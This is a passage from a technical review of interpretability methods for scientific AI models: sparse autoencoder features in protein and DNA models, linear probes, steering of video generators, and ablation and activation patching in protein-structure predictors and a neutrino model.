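Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, studied a larger ESM-2 with 650 million weights. They trained TopK autoencoders on a million proteins and tested whether each feature could predict a protein's family. They called a feature family-specific if its F1 score exceeded 0.7 for some family. For this test, they grouped the proteins at 30 percent sequence identity to avoid counting near-copies as separate evidence.

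Many features are specific to one protein family. One is strongly active on the central helix of beta-lactamases, enzymes that let bacteria resist penicillin, and only weakly active on similar helices in other proteins. Other features are general, such as one for disordered regions, the parts of proteins with no fixed shape. Adams and colleagues found separate features for the start of a helix, for helices buried inside the protein and for helices of a certain length, but no single feature for all helices.

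The number of family features depends on the settings. Allowing fewer active features produced more family features, as did enlarging the dictionary. They were most common in early-to-middle layers. A percentage from such a catalogue therefore does not measure the share of ESM-2 devoted to protein families.

Adams and colleagues also trained linear probes on the features to predict properties of proteins, then inspected the features with the largest weights to explain the predictions. These probes performed about as well as probes on ESM-2's raw activations, and their weights revealed some shortcuts. In layer 4, the most important feature for recognising helices detects proline, an amino acid that often occurs at the ends of helices. To predict whether a protein tolerates heat, the probe in layer 24 relied on features for single amino acids. For instance, a feature for glutamine lowered the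 predicted stability. The weights show how the probes use the features, but ESM-2 itself might use them differently or not at all.

In *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations* (*PNAS*, 2025), Gujral, Bafna and colleagues applied autoencoders and transcoders to ESM-2. According to MIT CSAIL's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, they expanded activations of 480 numbers to 20,000 features and had Claude describe them. They also matched features to the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what proteins do. Its terms apply to whole proteins, so a match can show that a feature is active in the right proteins, but not in the right part of each protein.

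Three groups have found biologically recognisable features in ESM-2 using different autoencoders and different sources of labels, so the features are unlikely to be an artefact of one set-up. The results are weaker evidence about protein models in general, because all three groups studied the same family of models.

### Labels during training, and features of pairs

Unlike the studies above, *ProtSAE* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses the labels, along with other knowledge about proteins, when training the autoencoder, to encourage different features to represent different biological concepts. The method forces some features to be active and rescales them to keep the reconstruction accurate. Liu and colleagues report that the resulting features are more interpretable than those of earlier autoencoders, that probes using them perform better, and that reconstruction is good.

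If an ordinary autoencoder produces a zinc-finger feature, that is mild evidence that zinc fingers are a natural unit in the network's activations. The drawback of ProtSAE is that its features don't provide this evidence, because it is trained to match them to known concepts. A ProtSAE feature that works on new proteins can still show that the information is decodable, but a probe can show that too. ProtSAE may be more useful for modification, where the researcher already knows which property to control, and Liu and colleagues present steering as a possible use.

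*PairSAE* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to co-folding models, which predict how a protein and other molecules fit together. These models keep a list of numbers for each position and for each ordered pair of positions, so a protein with 300 amino acids has 300 × 300 = 90,000 lists for pairs. A feature of a pair could represent a relation, such as two distant parts of the chain touching after the protein folds. To name such a feature, a researcher would need labels for relations. Some could come from distances in known structures, but a list of domains would help little.

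### Features in a DNA model

Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, is a language model for DNA that reads up to a million letters at a time. According to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, it learned from the genomes of bacteria, viruses, plants and animals, and was published in *Nature* after a preprint in February 2025. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* reports features for the boundaries between exons, the protein-coding parts of a gene, and introns, the parts that the cell cuts out. It also reports features for the secondary structure of proteins, meaning their helices and sheets. Evo 2 learned from DNA alone, but DNA specifies the order of a protein's amino acids, which largely determines its structure.

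Evo 2's feature 19746 is labelled "prophage", the DNA of a virus that has inserted itself into a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes, its activity closely matched the prophages' locations. In others, it was noisy or active in unrelated regions.

Lindsey and colleagues smoothed the feature's signal, grouped nearby activity, and scored the result with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The feature scored 0.636, which is impressive for a feature learned without any prophage labels. But the label fits the feature's activity unevenly, which a few well-chosen examples would not have revealed. A neural-network classifier that they trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, which suggests that one feature doesn't capture everything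 Evo 2 represents about prophages. The best existing tool, geNomad, scored 0.11 higher than the classifier.

### From a match to a use

All these matches show that information is decodable, but not that the model uses it. A zinc-finger feature could help ESM-2 predict hidden amino acids, because zinc fingers have cysteines and histidines at predictable places, or it could be a by-product that no later layer uses. Simon and Zou analysed only the activations at visible amino acids. For a feature found there to affect the prediction of a hidden one, later layers would have to carry its information to the hidden position, which a match with a label can't show.

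The same problem arose earlier with attention, the mechanism by which these models pass information between positions. The review *From conservation scores to language models* notes that up to 63 percent of strong attention links in protein models connect amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3 percent by chance. It adds that this does not prove that the model relies on structure for its predictions.

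InterPLM includes some causal evidence. When Simon and Zou replaced a layer's activations in ESM-2 with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model kept between 98.4 and 100 percent of its predictive performance, depending on the layer, where 0 percent is its performance with that layer set to zero. The dictionary as a whole therefore preserves nearly all the information needed for the model's predictions, but this test doesn't show which features matter.

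Simon and Zou also ran a small steering experiment on three features that are active on glycines in collagen's pattern, which has a glycine at every third position. They took a sequence of seven amino acids with a glycine in second place and a hidden amino acid in fifth, then increased the activations of these features only at the visible glycine. The predicted probability of glycine rose there and at the hidden position three places later. In longer sequences, the effect recurred at later hidden positions and faded around the fifth one.

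The controls make this more convincing. Three randomly chosen features had a weaker effect on the hidden position. The three features that best matched glycine also had a weaker effect there, and mainly affected the position where Simon and Zou applied them. Two of these glycine features had F1 scores of 0.99 or higher, so a near-perfect match with a label did not indicate how a feature would affect predictions elsewhere in the sequence.

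Even so, the experiment tested only one simple pattern in a few short sequences, with the features turned up to as much as twice their natural maximum. It shows that these features can influence a prediction. Showing that ESM-2 normally relies on them would require removing them while the model processes real collagen sequences and checking whether its predictions get worse.

Adams and colleagues steered the model with family-specific features and found that its output changed least at positions that evolution has conserved. They suggest that the steered sequence stays "aware" of what its family conserves. But the model is probably most certain at conserved positions, so many kinds of disturbance would change its output least there. They also ran the rest of the model from the autoencoder's reconstruction, apparently without adding back the reconstruction error, which may have caused some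 of the change. Steering with a random feature of similar strength would help separate these explanations.

### Features without a name

Matching features to databases favours what biologists have already named, and some of the databases are small. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* points out that the main database of short motifs in eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi) held only about 350 in 2025. It also notes that methods trained on such databases inherit their biases. InterPLM partly shares this problem, because Simon and Zou chose their autoencoders by how well they matched Swiss-Prot.

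Some apparent false alarms are due to labels missing from the Swiss-Prot database. One InterPLM feature is active on a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a motif found in certain enzymes. Every protein with a high activation had the Nudix label except one, and a second database, InterPro, lists a Nudix motif for that protein. Simon and Zou found a similar gap for a family of protein-cutting enzymes. In a third case, they used a feature to identify possible binding sites for magnesium and a sugar-carrying molecule in some bacterial enzymes, but nobody had yet confirmed those sites. The first two cases are useful corrections to Swiss-Prot but not new biology, since another database already had the information.

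Three chosen examples can't establish how often the database is at fault, but Lindsey and colleagues offer a rough comparison. They examined 305 stretches of bacterial DNA that at least two genome models had flagged as prophages but that the published annotations did not include. They judged 22 to be likely phages and 92 possible ones. Most of the other 191 showed only weak signs of a phage or looked like other kinds of mobile DNA. These flags came from the models' predictions rather than from sparse-autoencoder features, so the rate for features could differ. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a feature is right whenever it disagrees with a database.

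A feature with no match anywhere has to be interpreted using other evidence. Adams and colleagues do this by linking features to a measured property. They trained a probe to predict where in the cell a protein ends up, and the top features for the nucleus included one that responds to two clusters of lysine and arginine separated by about ten other amino acids, a known signal for import into the nucleus. They argue that if this signal had been unknown, the probe would have provided a strong hypothesis. That is fair, although it's easier to pick out the important feature when one already knows the answer.

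For membrane proteins, the same probe gave weight to a feature that is mostly active on runs of alanine, and Adams and colleagues could not explain why. They suggest biased training data, a flaw in the autoencoder or in ESM-2, or an undiscovered mechanism. A simpler explanation may be that the parts of proteins that cross membranes are rich in water-avoiding amino acids, and alanine is mildly water-avoiding. One testable hypothesis is that the runs of alanine help send proteins to the membrane. If so, replacing them should change where the proteins end up, while an equally large change elsewhere in the chain should not. Before a laboratory test, it would be worth checking that the feature reappears in other training runs and in unrelated proteins.

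*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* applied sparse autoencoders to a protein model fine-tuned to predict the temperature at which nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, unfold. Some features associated with high temperatures corresponded to known stabilisers, such as bonds between sulphur atoms. Others corresponded to amino acids that nobody had previously linked to stability. Experts had to interpret the features by hand, and the new amino acids are only candidates, but a laboratory could test them by mutating them one at a time and measuring whether the nanobody unfolds at a lower temperature.

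## Probing for known quantities and what a successful probe shows

A probe, unlike a sparse autoencoder, starts from a quantity the researcher has already chosen, such as wind speed. Fitting a probe is easy, and most of the work is ruling out uninteresting reasons for a good score.

### Fitting and testing a probe

For a quantity measured on a scale, the usual choice is a linear probe:

$$\hat{s} = w \cdot h + b$$

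Here $h$ is the activation, $\hat{s}$ the estimate, $w$ a list with one weight for each number in the activation, and $b$ a constant. The network itself stays fixed. Fitting means choosing $w$ and $b$ to make the following as small as possible over $N$ examples with known values $s_i$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i - w\cdot h_i - b)^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2$$

The last term, the ridge penalty, keeps the weights small, which helps when there are more weights than examples. The usual score is $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect estimates, 0 for estimates no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

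For a yes/no question, a logistic probe turns the same sum into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}$$

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. Fitting minimises the average of $-\log p$ over the "yes" examples and $-\log(1-p)$ over the "no" examples, so confident mistakes increase the average the most.

A probe with hundreds of weights can memorise the examples it is fitted to, so only its score on new, independent examples counts. Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, probed video generators with 200 simulated videos per scenario. They used each video's frames either all for fitting or all for testing. Weather data need the same care, because two snapshots six hours apart show nearly the same storm.

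Researchers normally fit a separate probe at each layer and compare the scores. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, did this for a network trained on planetary orbits, with gravitational force as the target. In the early layers, a small neural network extracted the force better than a linear probe. The linear probe improved with depth and did best at block 9, where its estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. They chose this block using the same 50 test sets on which they report the correlation, so 0.91 is probably slightly too high.

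A peak in probe accuracy at one layer can mean very little. In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) used logistic probes on VideoMAE, a network that learns from video by filling in hidden patches, to distinguish physically possible scenes from impossible ones. Accuracy was highest in layer 5, at 70.1 percent, but layer 0 reached 69.8 percent, give or take 3.5 points.

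### When the event is rare

Suppose a weather dataset contains 100 places with a cyclone and 1,000,000 without. A probe that always answers no is right 99.99 percent of the time but finds none of the cyclones.

The ordinary logistic loss has a similar weakness. Calm places make up nearly all of the sum, so a probe can reach a low loss by giving every place a probability of about 1 in 10,000. A balanced loss averages over the two groups separately:

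$$L = -\frac{1}{2N_+}\sum_{\text{cyclone}} \log p_i \;-\; \frac{1}{2N_-}\sum_{\text{calm}} \log(1-p_i)$$

$N_+$ and $N_-$ are the numbers of cyclone and calm places. Each cyclone place now counts as much as 10,000 calm ones, so missing one greatly increases the loss. But the weighting also distorts the probabilities, which now describe an imaginary world where half of all places have a cyclone. Even if the probe is well calibrated for that world, an output of 0.5 means a real chance of only about 1 in 10,000, and the output has to reach 0.9999 before the real chance is one half.

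Suppose that with a cut-off of 0.5 the balanced probe finds 90 of the 100 cyclone places and raises false alarms at 1 percent of the calm ones. A stricter cut-off might find 60 and raise false alarms at 0.01 percent:

| Probe | Cyclone places found | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 | 0 | 99.990% | undefined | 0% |
| Cut-off 0.5 | 90 | 10,000 | 98.999% | 0.9% | 90% |
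| Stricter cut-off | 60 | 100 | 99.986% | 37.5% | 60% |

The useless probe has the highest accuracy. The cut-off of 0.5 has the highest recall, but 99 percent of its alarms are false. The stricter cut-off finds a third fewer cyclone locations but raises 99 percent fewer false alarms.

Precision also depends on the mix of examples in the test. With 100 cyclone places and 100 calm ones, the cut-off of 0.5 would give 90 true alarms and 1 false alarm, a precision of 99 percent. It therefore makes sense to balance the loss but test on data with the natural proportions. F1 also depends on the mix, so the F1 of 0.48 for GraphCast's cyclone feature is comparable only with the scores of detectors tested on similar data.

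### Other reasons for a good score

A quantity that a probe can read from inside a network may be just as easy to read from the input, so researchers fit the same kind of probe to the input and compare. Kneifl and colleagues, for example, could read the strength of gravity from inside the video generator Wan 2.1 with an $R^2$ of 0.92, which was 0.65 higher than from the input.

This control works only if the two probes have the same form. Internò and colleagues probed fluid-simulation networks for the total internal energy of a gas. In one simulation, this is 1.5 times the pressure, summed over the grid, and pressure is one of the network's inputs. Their probe of the network used the same weights at every grid point and summed the results, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.83 with the true values. The raw-input probe reached only 0.32, but it had a separate weight for every value on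 the grid. With shared weights, it could have computed the current energy exactly by multiplying the pressure by 1.5. The target was the energy one step later, which is probably not very different. The gap between 0.83 and 0.32 is therefore poor evidence that the network had computed the energy.

Even if a probe does better on the network's activations than on the raw input, training may not be the reason, because layers with random weights may also make a quantity easier to read. As with sparse autoencoders, ruling this out requires a comparison with a randomly initialised network of the same design. Kneifl and colleagues report no such comparison.

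Shuffling labels between videos tests whether information leaks from the fitting data to the test data. If frames of one video were in both sets, a probe could score well by identifying the video and outputting its label, even a false one. After shuffling, Kneifl and colleagues obtained an average $R^2$ of −0.056, slightly worse than always predicting the mean label, so there was no sign of such a leak.

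Shuffling can't reveal whether a probe is reading a correlated quantity instead of the intended one. In the same study, kinetic energy had a correlation of 0.73 with total mass, and heavier balls were larger, so a probe for energy could partly be measuring size. The best remedy is to use data in which the quantities vary independently, which a simulator can provide. With real cyclones, one could test the probe on other weather systems that rotate equally fast.

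A probe can also be too powerful. A large enough neural network could learn on its own to calculate gravitational force from positions and masses, and its success would reveal nothing about the network under study. Internò and colleagues found an example in simulated supernovae. Their networks predicted the explosions badly, and the best linear probe's energy estimates were off by about 140 percent on average. When the researchers retrained an entire network to estimate the energy, the error fell to 18 percent, and most of that improvement must have come from the retraining. Linear probes reduce this risk, but they miss information stored in a more complicated form, like the force in the early layers of the orbit network.

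### Did the orbit network learn Newton's law?

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained the orbit network on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones. The network is a transformer, the design behind most language models, with 109 million weights. On new solar systems its $R^2$ was above 0.9999. But orbits can be predicted without a law of gravity, as Kepler did by describing them as ellipses long before Newton explained them with one. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the network had learned something like Newton's law or only a description of orbits, like Kepler's.

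They avoided ordinary probes because several descriptions of a solar system may be decodable from the same activations, and a probe can't show which one the network uses. Their "inductive-bias probe" instead fine-tunes the network (continues its training) on a small new task and examines how it generalises. If the network organises orbits by their Newtonian state (masses, relative positions and relative velocities), it should treat systems with similar states alike.

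They created 100 tasks with 100 examples each, in which the right answer was a simple function of the state, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each task. They compared these copies with an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state. The oracle gave similar answers for similar states, but the copies of the network often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

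They also fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force, which follows

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

for two bodies with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$. They then ran symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits the data, on the network's predictions for five samples of solar systems. It returned five different formulas, all wrong. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't even contain the distance. An oracle recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was feasible. A new network trained only on pairs of bodies with similar masses did no better.

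A poor result on this kind of test doesn't mean that the original training was useless. Vafa and colleagues also tested transformers on the board game Othello, scoring them on whether they gave the same answer to different games that led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on game moves scored 0.703 and an untrained one scored 0.708. Yet when the researchers fine-tuned both to predict which colour had more pieces, the one already trained on game moves was right 95.6 percent of the time and the other 75.4 percent.

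Internò and colleagues repeated the orbit experiment and attributed the network's poor force predictions to fine-tuning. The fine-tuned network's predictions had a correlation of only 0.05 with the true forces, compared with 0.91 for the linear probe on the unmodified network and 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw input. They found that fine-tuning had changed the deeper layers most, and that the neurons there had become less correlated with speed and distance. They argue that because the star had the same mass throughout the fine-tuning data, fine-tuning tended to remove information that was no longer necessary for the predictions.

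This is good evidence that fine-tuning can destroy information. But the constant star mass can't explain the five wrong formulas, because Vafa and colleagues obtained them after fine-tuning on systems whose stars ranged from 0.5 to 5 solar masses. Force could also have been decodable all along without guiding how the network learned new tasks.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the network failed and blame its input format. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own randomly initialised vector, so the vectors for neighbouring positions started out unrelated. A linear probe on these vectors recovered position with an $R^2$ of about 0 before training and 0.86 afterwards. Even at 0.86, the positions recovered from a circular orbit formed a blurred cloud.

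Liu and colleagues then trained new transformers on continuous coordinates. When the network received 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it received only two, $R^2$ was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. They call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions, so higher accuracy did not indicate a more Newtonian representation.

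The two replies draw opposite conclusions from similar numbers. Liu and colleagues regard an $R^2$ of about 0.9 for force as typical of a network that fits ellipses. Internò and colleagues regard a correlation of 0.91, which corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.83 at best, as a sign that the network had learned the physics. Force depends on the distance to the star, which is also useful for tracing an ellipse, so a fairly high score is unsurprising whether the network learned the physics or only fits ellipses. Both replies use decoding to infer what the network learned. A test that could settle the matter would remove the force information and check whether the predicted orbits get worse.

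A study of a simpler system, the harmonic oscillator (for example, a weight on a spring), combined two correlational criteria with two causal ones, according to IAIFI, an institute for AI and physics. It concluded that a transformer's output depended on an internal version of the matrix exponential, which physicists use to solve the same problem.

### Reading and steering video generators

Kneifl and colleagues used probes both to read physical quantities and to change the output. They studied Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0, which generate a video from an image and a text prompt. These are not scientific predictors, because their makers did not train them specifically to get the physics right, and such models often violate basic physical rules. But a simulator can supply the true values for the probes, and it is easy to see whether steering the model changed the motion in the video.

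The generators start from random noise and remove it step by step. Kneifl and colleagues added noise to simulated videos of rolling, colliding and flying balls, passed the noisy videos through each network once, and probed the average activation around the balls. The table gives the $R^2$, averaged over layers, when noise and signal were equally strong.

| Quantity | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 | Usable steering direction? |
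|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling direction (left–right) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.87 | Yes |
| Rolling speed | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 | No |
| Launch angle | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.83 | No |
| Strength of gravity | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.61 | No |
| Total momentum in a collision | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.58 | No |
| Angle between colliding balls' paths | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.03 | No |

Gravity is the most interesting case because the network has to combine several frames to infer it. A probe can read the result mainly near the ball, and averaging over the whole picture gave an $R^2$ of only 0.13 in Wan. Kneifl and colleagues conclude that the networks add information beyond their input. Strictly speaking, the information must already have been in the input, in a form that a linear probe couldn't read, because the activations are calculated from the input.

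Kneifl and colleagues obtained a usable steering direction only for left–right rolling, using a probe with separate weights for every position. The high-scoring probes in the table read an average over many positions, so each provides a single vector, and adding that vector everywhere spoiled the video before the ball changed course. With the new probe, they rotated each activation about a quarter of the way towards the matching part of the probe's direction, in one layer and only during the first quarter of the denoising steps.

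They tried this on 52 random starting points from which the ball normally rolled left. The ball then rolled right in 45 percent of cases in Wan, 35 percent in CogVideoX and 31 percent in Open-Sora. Asking for rightward motion in the prompt worked in 30 percent of cases in Wan and in less than 5 percent in the other two.

As a control, the push was reversed, and no ball rolled right. This is a fairly weak test, because the reversed push was towards the left anyway. A push of the same size in a random direction would have been more informative. The reversed push does show that disturbances of this size often damage the video, but that the damage alone never made a ball roll right. In Open-Sora, only a third of the balls still moved clearly to the left.

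Kneifl and colleagues tracked the ball in the finished video, so their result concerns the output. Alam's steering experiment on VideoMAE does not. Alam added the probe's own direction to the activations in layer 5, with strength $\alpha$, and then scored them with the same probe:

$$w \cdot \left(h + \alpha \frac{w}{\|w\|}\right) + b = (w\cdot h + b) + \alpha \|w\|$$

The probe's score has to rise by $\alpha\|w\|$, however the change affects the rest of the network. A change in a later layer can't affect a probe on an earlier one, yet Alam also took the absence of any effect from steering after layer 5 to show that the physics is localised in layer 5 and earlier.

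### What probes are good for

Probes are most useful when the researcher can name the quantity and has reliable measurements of it. They can also be used for monitoring. A fitted linear probe computes only one weighted sum per position, so it could run alongside every forecast and flag cases where the storm it decodes from the network's activations differs from the storm the network predicts. For this purpose, whether the network uses the decoded information matters less than whether the probe stays reliable in new conditions.

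Probes may not stay accurate when the videos change. Kneifl and colleagues applied their probes unchanged to videos with a different floor, object, camera angle or number of balls. The median $R^2$ was only 0.16, although the median correlation was 0.90. The probes mostly ranked the videos correctly, but the scale of their predictions had shifted, so an alarm with a fixed cut-off could have failed. Recalibrating with ten labelled videos raised the median $R^2$ to 0.88 in Wan and 0.91 in CogVideoX, but only to 0.30 in Open-Sora.

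Comparing probes across layers can also suggest where to intervene, but the layer that is easiest to read may not be the best one to change. Kneifl and colleagues cite work by Esmati and colleagues on video generators, in which the layers' decodability did not match their causal influence.

Even a well-controlled probe doesn't show whether the network uses the quantity, or whether it has learned the law that connects one quantity to another. Distance, mass and force could all be decodable from a network that never combines them according to Newton's law of gravitation. As Liu and colleagues point out, researchers also have to know what to look for, so a probe won't reveal a useful variable that nobody has thought of.

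## Removing information to see whether the network uses it

To test whether a network uses information that a probe can read from its activations, researchers edit the activations to remove that information while the network runs, then compare the output with that of an unedited run. The weights stay the same, so any difference in output comes from the edit. It is harder to tell whether the difference comes from removing that information or from some other effect of the edit.

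### Ablation, overwriting and patching

Suppose a direction $u$, of length one, tracks storms in the activation $h$. The component of $h$ along $u$ is $u \cdot h$, and ablation replaces it with a fixed value $c$:

$$h' = h + (c - u\cdot h)\,u$$

The edit sets the component along $u$ to $c$ and leaves everything at right angles to $u$ unchanged. Zero ablation uses $c = 0$, and mean ablation uses the average component over many inputs. A researcher can also choose a reference value, such as the component on a particular calm day.

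If the component is 10 on an average day and 12 in a severe storm, mean ablation sets it to 10, which makes the storm look average. Zero ablation sets it to 0, a value that never occurs, and the forecast may fail for reasons unrelated to storms. A researcher can also replace a whole layer's output with zeros or with its average. Researchers usually ablate a sparse-autoencoder feature by setting its strength to zero before decoding.

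Overwriting replaces a feature's value with one it had on a different kind of input. One might take the value a feature had on a stormy day, write it into a calm day's activations, and see whether the forecast develops a storm. Like steering, overwriting tests whether the feature is sufficient to produce an effect, whereas ablation tests whether it is necessary.

Activation patching usually replaces whole activations at once:

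1. Run the network on a donor input, such as a day with a hurricane, and save the activations at one layer.
2. Run it on a target input, such as a similar day without a hurricane, and record the forecast.
3. Run the target again, but put the donor's activations in place of the target's at that layer.
4. Measure how far the forecast has moved towards the donor's.

If the peak wind is 20 metres per second for the target, 50 for the donor and 35 after the patch, the patch has transferred half of the difference. Repeating the patch at every layer shows where the network holds the information behind the difference at each stage.

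Papers use different terms for these edits. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) calls all of them "activation patching", including replacement with zeros or noise. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) calls them interventions and classifies them by what replaces the original activation. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes using "activation patching" only for swapping activations between inputs, as in the steps above.

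### Controls, broken networks and backup copies

A matched control can be an edit of the same size in a random direction or the removal of another feature that is active just as often.

Studies of protein-structure predictors show how much such precautions matter. These networks predict the positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence. ESMFold, OpenFold (an open version of AlphaFold2) and Boltz-1 (modelled on AlphaFold3) all have a "trunk" of about 50 blocks. The trunk maintains a list of numbers for each amino acid and each pair of amino acids, and a final module turns these lists into a structure.

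Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, Not Sequence*, trained sparse autoencoders at five depths of ESMFold's trunk and estimated which early features drive which later ones. To test each link, they removed the early feature and measured how much the later one changed. The later feature changed 1.42 times as much as it did under a control edit matched for size and direction. The links are therefore real on average, but the control edit produces about 70 percent of the effect. The test did not measure changes in the predicted structure.

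A large edit can break the network. Hayes and Krishnan (2025), in *Quantifying the Role of OpenFold Components in Protein Structure Prediction*, removed whole types of layer from all 48 of OpenFold's blocks. They scored the results with the TM-score, which is 1 for a perfect match with the measured structure. All 154 proteins scored at least 0.7 with the intact network. Removing either of the network's two kinds of MLP lowered the score by a median of 0.765 or 0.829, leaving almost none of it.

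This collapse shows that OpenFold can't work without its MLPs, but it is weak evidence about what they do, because every later block received activations unlike any that occurred in training. The milder results are more informative. When Hayes and Krishnan removed two of OpenFold's three kinds of attention, the median loss was only 0.089, so the predictions for most of the proteins hardly depended on them.

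In *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1's trunk-diffusion boundary*, Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026) decided in advance to interpret an ablation only if its control left the predicted structure mostly intact, with a median displacement of at most 2 ångströms and little loss of confidence. At the end of the trunk, the control moved the structure by 1.3 ångströms. In the module that generates the coordinates, the controls moved it by 8 to 11 ångströms, so the researchers discarded the ablation results from that module.

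Ablation can also fail because the same information is available elsewhere in the network or because later layers restore it. Jedryszek and colleagues set every amino acid's component along a "helix" direction to its average. Compared with removing a random direction, this changed the share of amino acids in helices by at most 0.4 percentage points, although adding the direction had raised that share by 3.9 points.

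They then made a stronger edit that removed all differences between the average activations of helices, strands and loosely structured coils within each protein. The overall amounts of helix and coil still barely changed. After a similar edit, a new linear probe could no longer tell the three apart, but a probe that also used squares and products of the activations still could, though less well than before. The edit also did not change the lists for pairs. Jedryszek and colleagues therefore leave open whether Boltz-1 needs this information.

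### Patching a hairpin into a helix

In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) used activation patching to find where in the trunk a stretch of protein becomes a helix or a hairpin (two strands side by side, joined by a tight turn). In one version, the donor protein contained a hairpin and the target contained two helices joined by a loop. They replaced the activations for 15 to 20 amino acids of the target with those of the donor's hairpin. A standard program then checked whether the predicted structure had a hairpin there. They also ran the reverse experiment, with helices as donors.

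The study used 200 target proteins and about 10,000 donor–target combinations. Patching both kinds of list in all 48 blocks produced the donor's shape in about 40 percent of cases. In those roughly 4,000 cases, Lu and colleagues then patched one kind of list in one block at a time.

Patches to the amino-acid lists worked only in about the first eight blocks, and their success rate peaked at about 40 percent at the start. Patches to the pair lists began to work around block 25 and were most successful near block 35 in ESMFold and OpenFold. These rates cover only cases where the full patch had worked, so the best single-block patch may succeed in only about a sixth of all combinations.

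The pattern suggests that the early blocks copy information from the amino-acid lists into the pair lists. Lu and colleagues tested this by disabling the pathway from the amino-acid lists to the pair lists. When they disabled it in the first 15 blocks of the trunk, an early patch almost never produced a hairpin. Disabling the opposite pathway as a control had little effect, so the result depended on the direction of information flow and not just on the disruption.

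They also found direct evidence that later blocks can undo an edit. After they patched the pair lists in block 0, the lists soon drifted back towards their values in an unpatched run, probably because the unpatched amino-acid lists kept writing the target's information into them. In Boltz-1, amino-acid lists can write to pair lists only in the first four blocks. If this explanation is right, patches to Boltz-1's pair lists should last in the later blocks, and they did work across nearly all of its trunk. A researcher who had patched only ESMFold's early pair lists might have concluded that the pair lists don't matter.

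The donor activations can also come from a different network. Lu and colleagues fitted a linear map from OpenFold's pair lists to ESMFold's and patched the translated activations into ESMFold. The best success rate was about 15 percent, compared with 22 percent for ESMFold's own activations. This is stronger evidence of a shared representation than similarity scores would be, because ESMFold could use the translated activations.

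Some of the patched structures may bear little resemblance to real proteins. The predictors gave them low confidence, and a program that designs sequences for a given shape found none that would fold into them. Patching also produced hairpins more often than putting the donor's amino acids into the target's sequence. Lu and colleagues take this to mean that the activations carry more information than the raw sequence. That is reasonable, but it also means a patch can force a structure that the network would not predict for any natural input. The experiments are therefore better evidence of where ESMFold represents a hairpin than of why a real protein forms one.

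### PolarBERT and its direction head

The results of removing information are easier to interpret when there are fewer routes to the output. In PolarBERT, a neutrino-event model, the output head receives a single activation for each event. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues used this single input to test what the head depends on (*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, 2026).

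PolarBERT works with simulated data from IceCube, a detector made of light sensors in the Antarctic ice. Its input is a list of up to 127 light pulses, each with a time, a sensor number, a charge (roughly, the amount of light) and a flag for "auxiliary" pulses, which the detector doesn't record in full and are more likely to be noise. PolarBERT first learned to fill in hidden sensor numbers and estimate the total charge, then to predict the neutrino's direction. Its eight layers condense each event into a summary of 256 numbers, and the direction head calculates its prediction from this summary alone. Information removed from the summary therefore can't reach the prediction through another part of the network, though the summary may still contain a second copy of it.

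Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues divided one million events into five separate sets:

| Share of events | Purpose |
|---|---|
| 75% | Training the sparse autoencoder |
| 10% | Choosing its settings |
| 7% | Finding features that match a concept |
| 6% | Confirming those matches |
| 2% | Removing or overwriting features |

The fourth set guards against chance matches, as the second half of the proteins did for InterPLM.

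The dictionary has 1,024 features, of which 16 are active on an average event. Replacing the summary with the autoencoder's reconstruction moved the predicted direction by 0.65 degrees on average, so the autoencoder itself barely disturbs the prediction. Replacing the summary with the average summary moved the direction by 56 degrees, so the prediction depends heavily on the summary. The researchers didn't add the reconstruction error back after an edit, so information in that error couldn't replace a removed feature.

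The rules for naming features were fixed before each test. A main candidate had to separate two kinds of event with an AUROC of at least 0.75. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen event of the right kind scores higher than one of the wrong kind, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. To be validated, the feature had to pass again on new events, and when the two kinds of event were similar in pulse count, total charge and direction.

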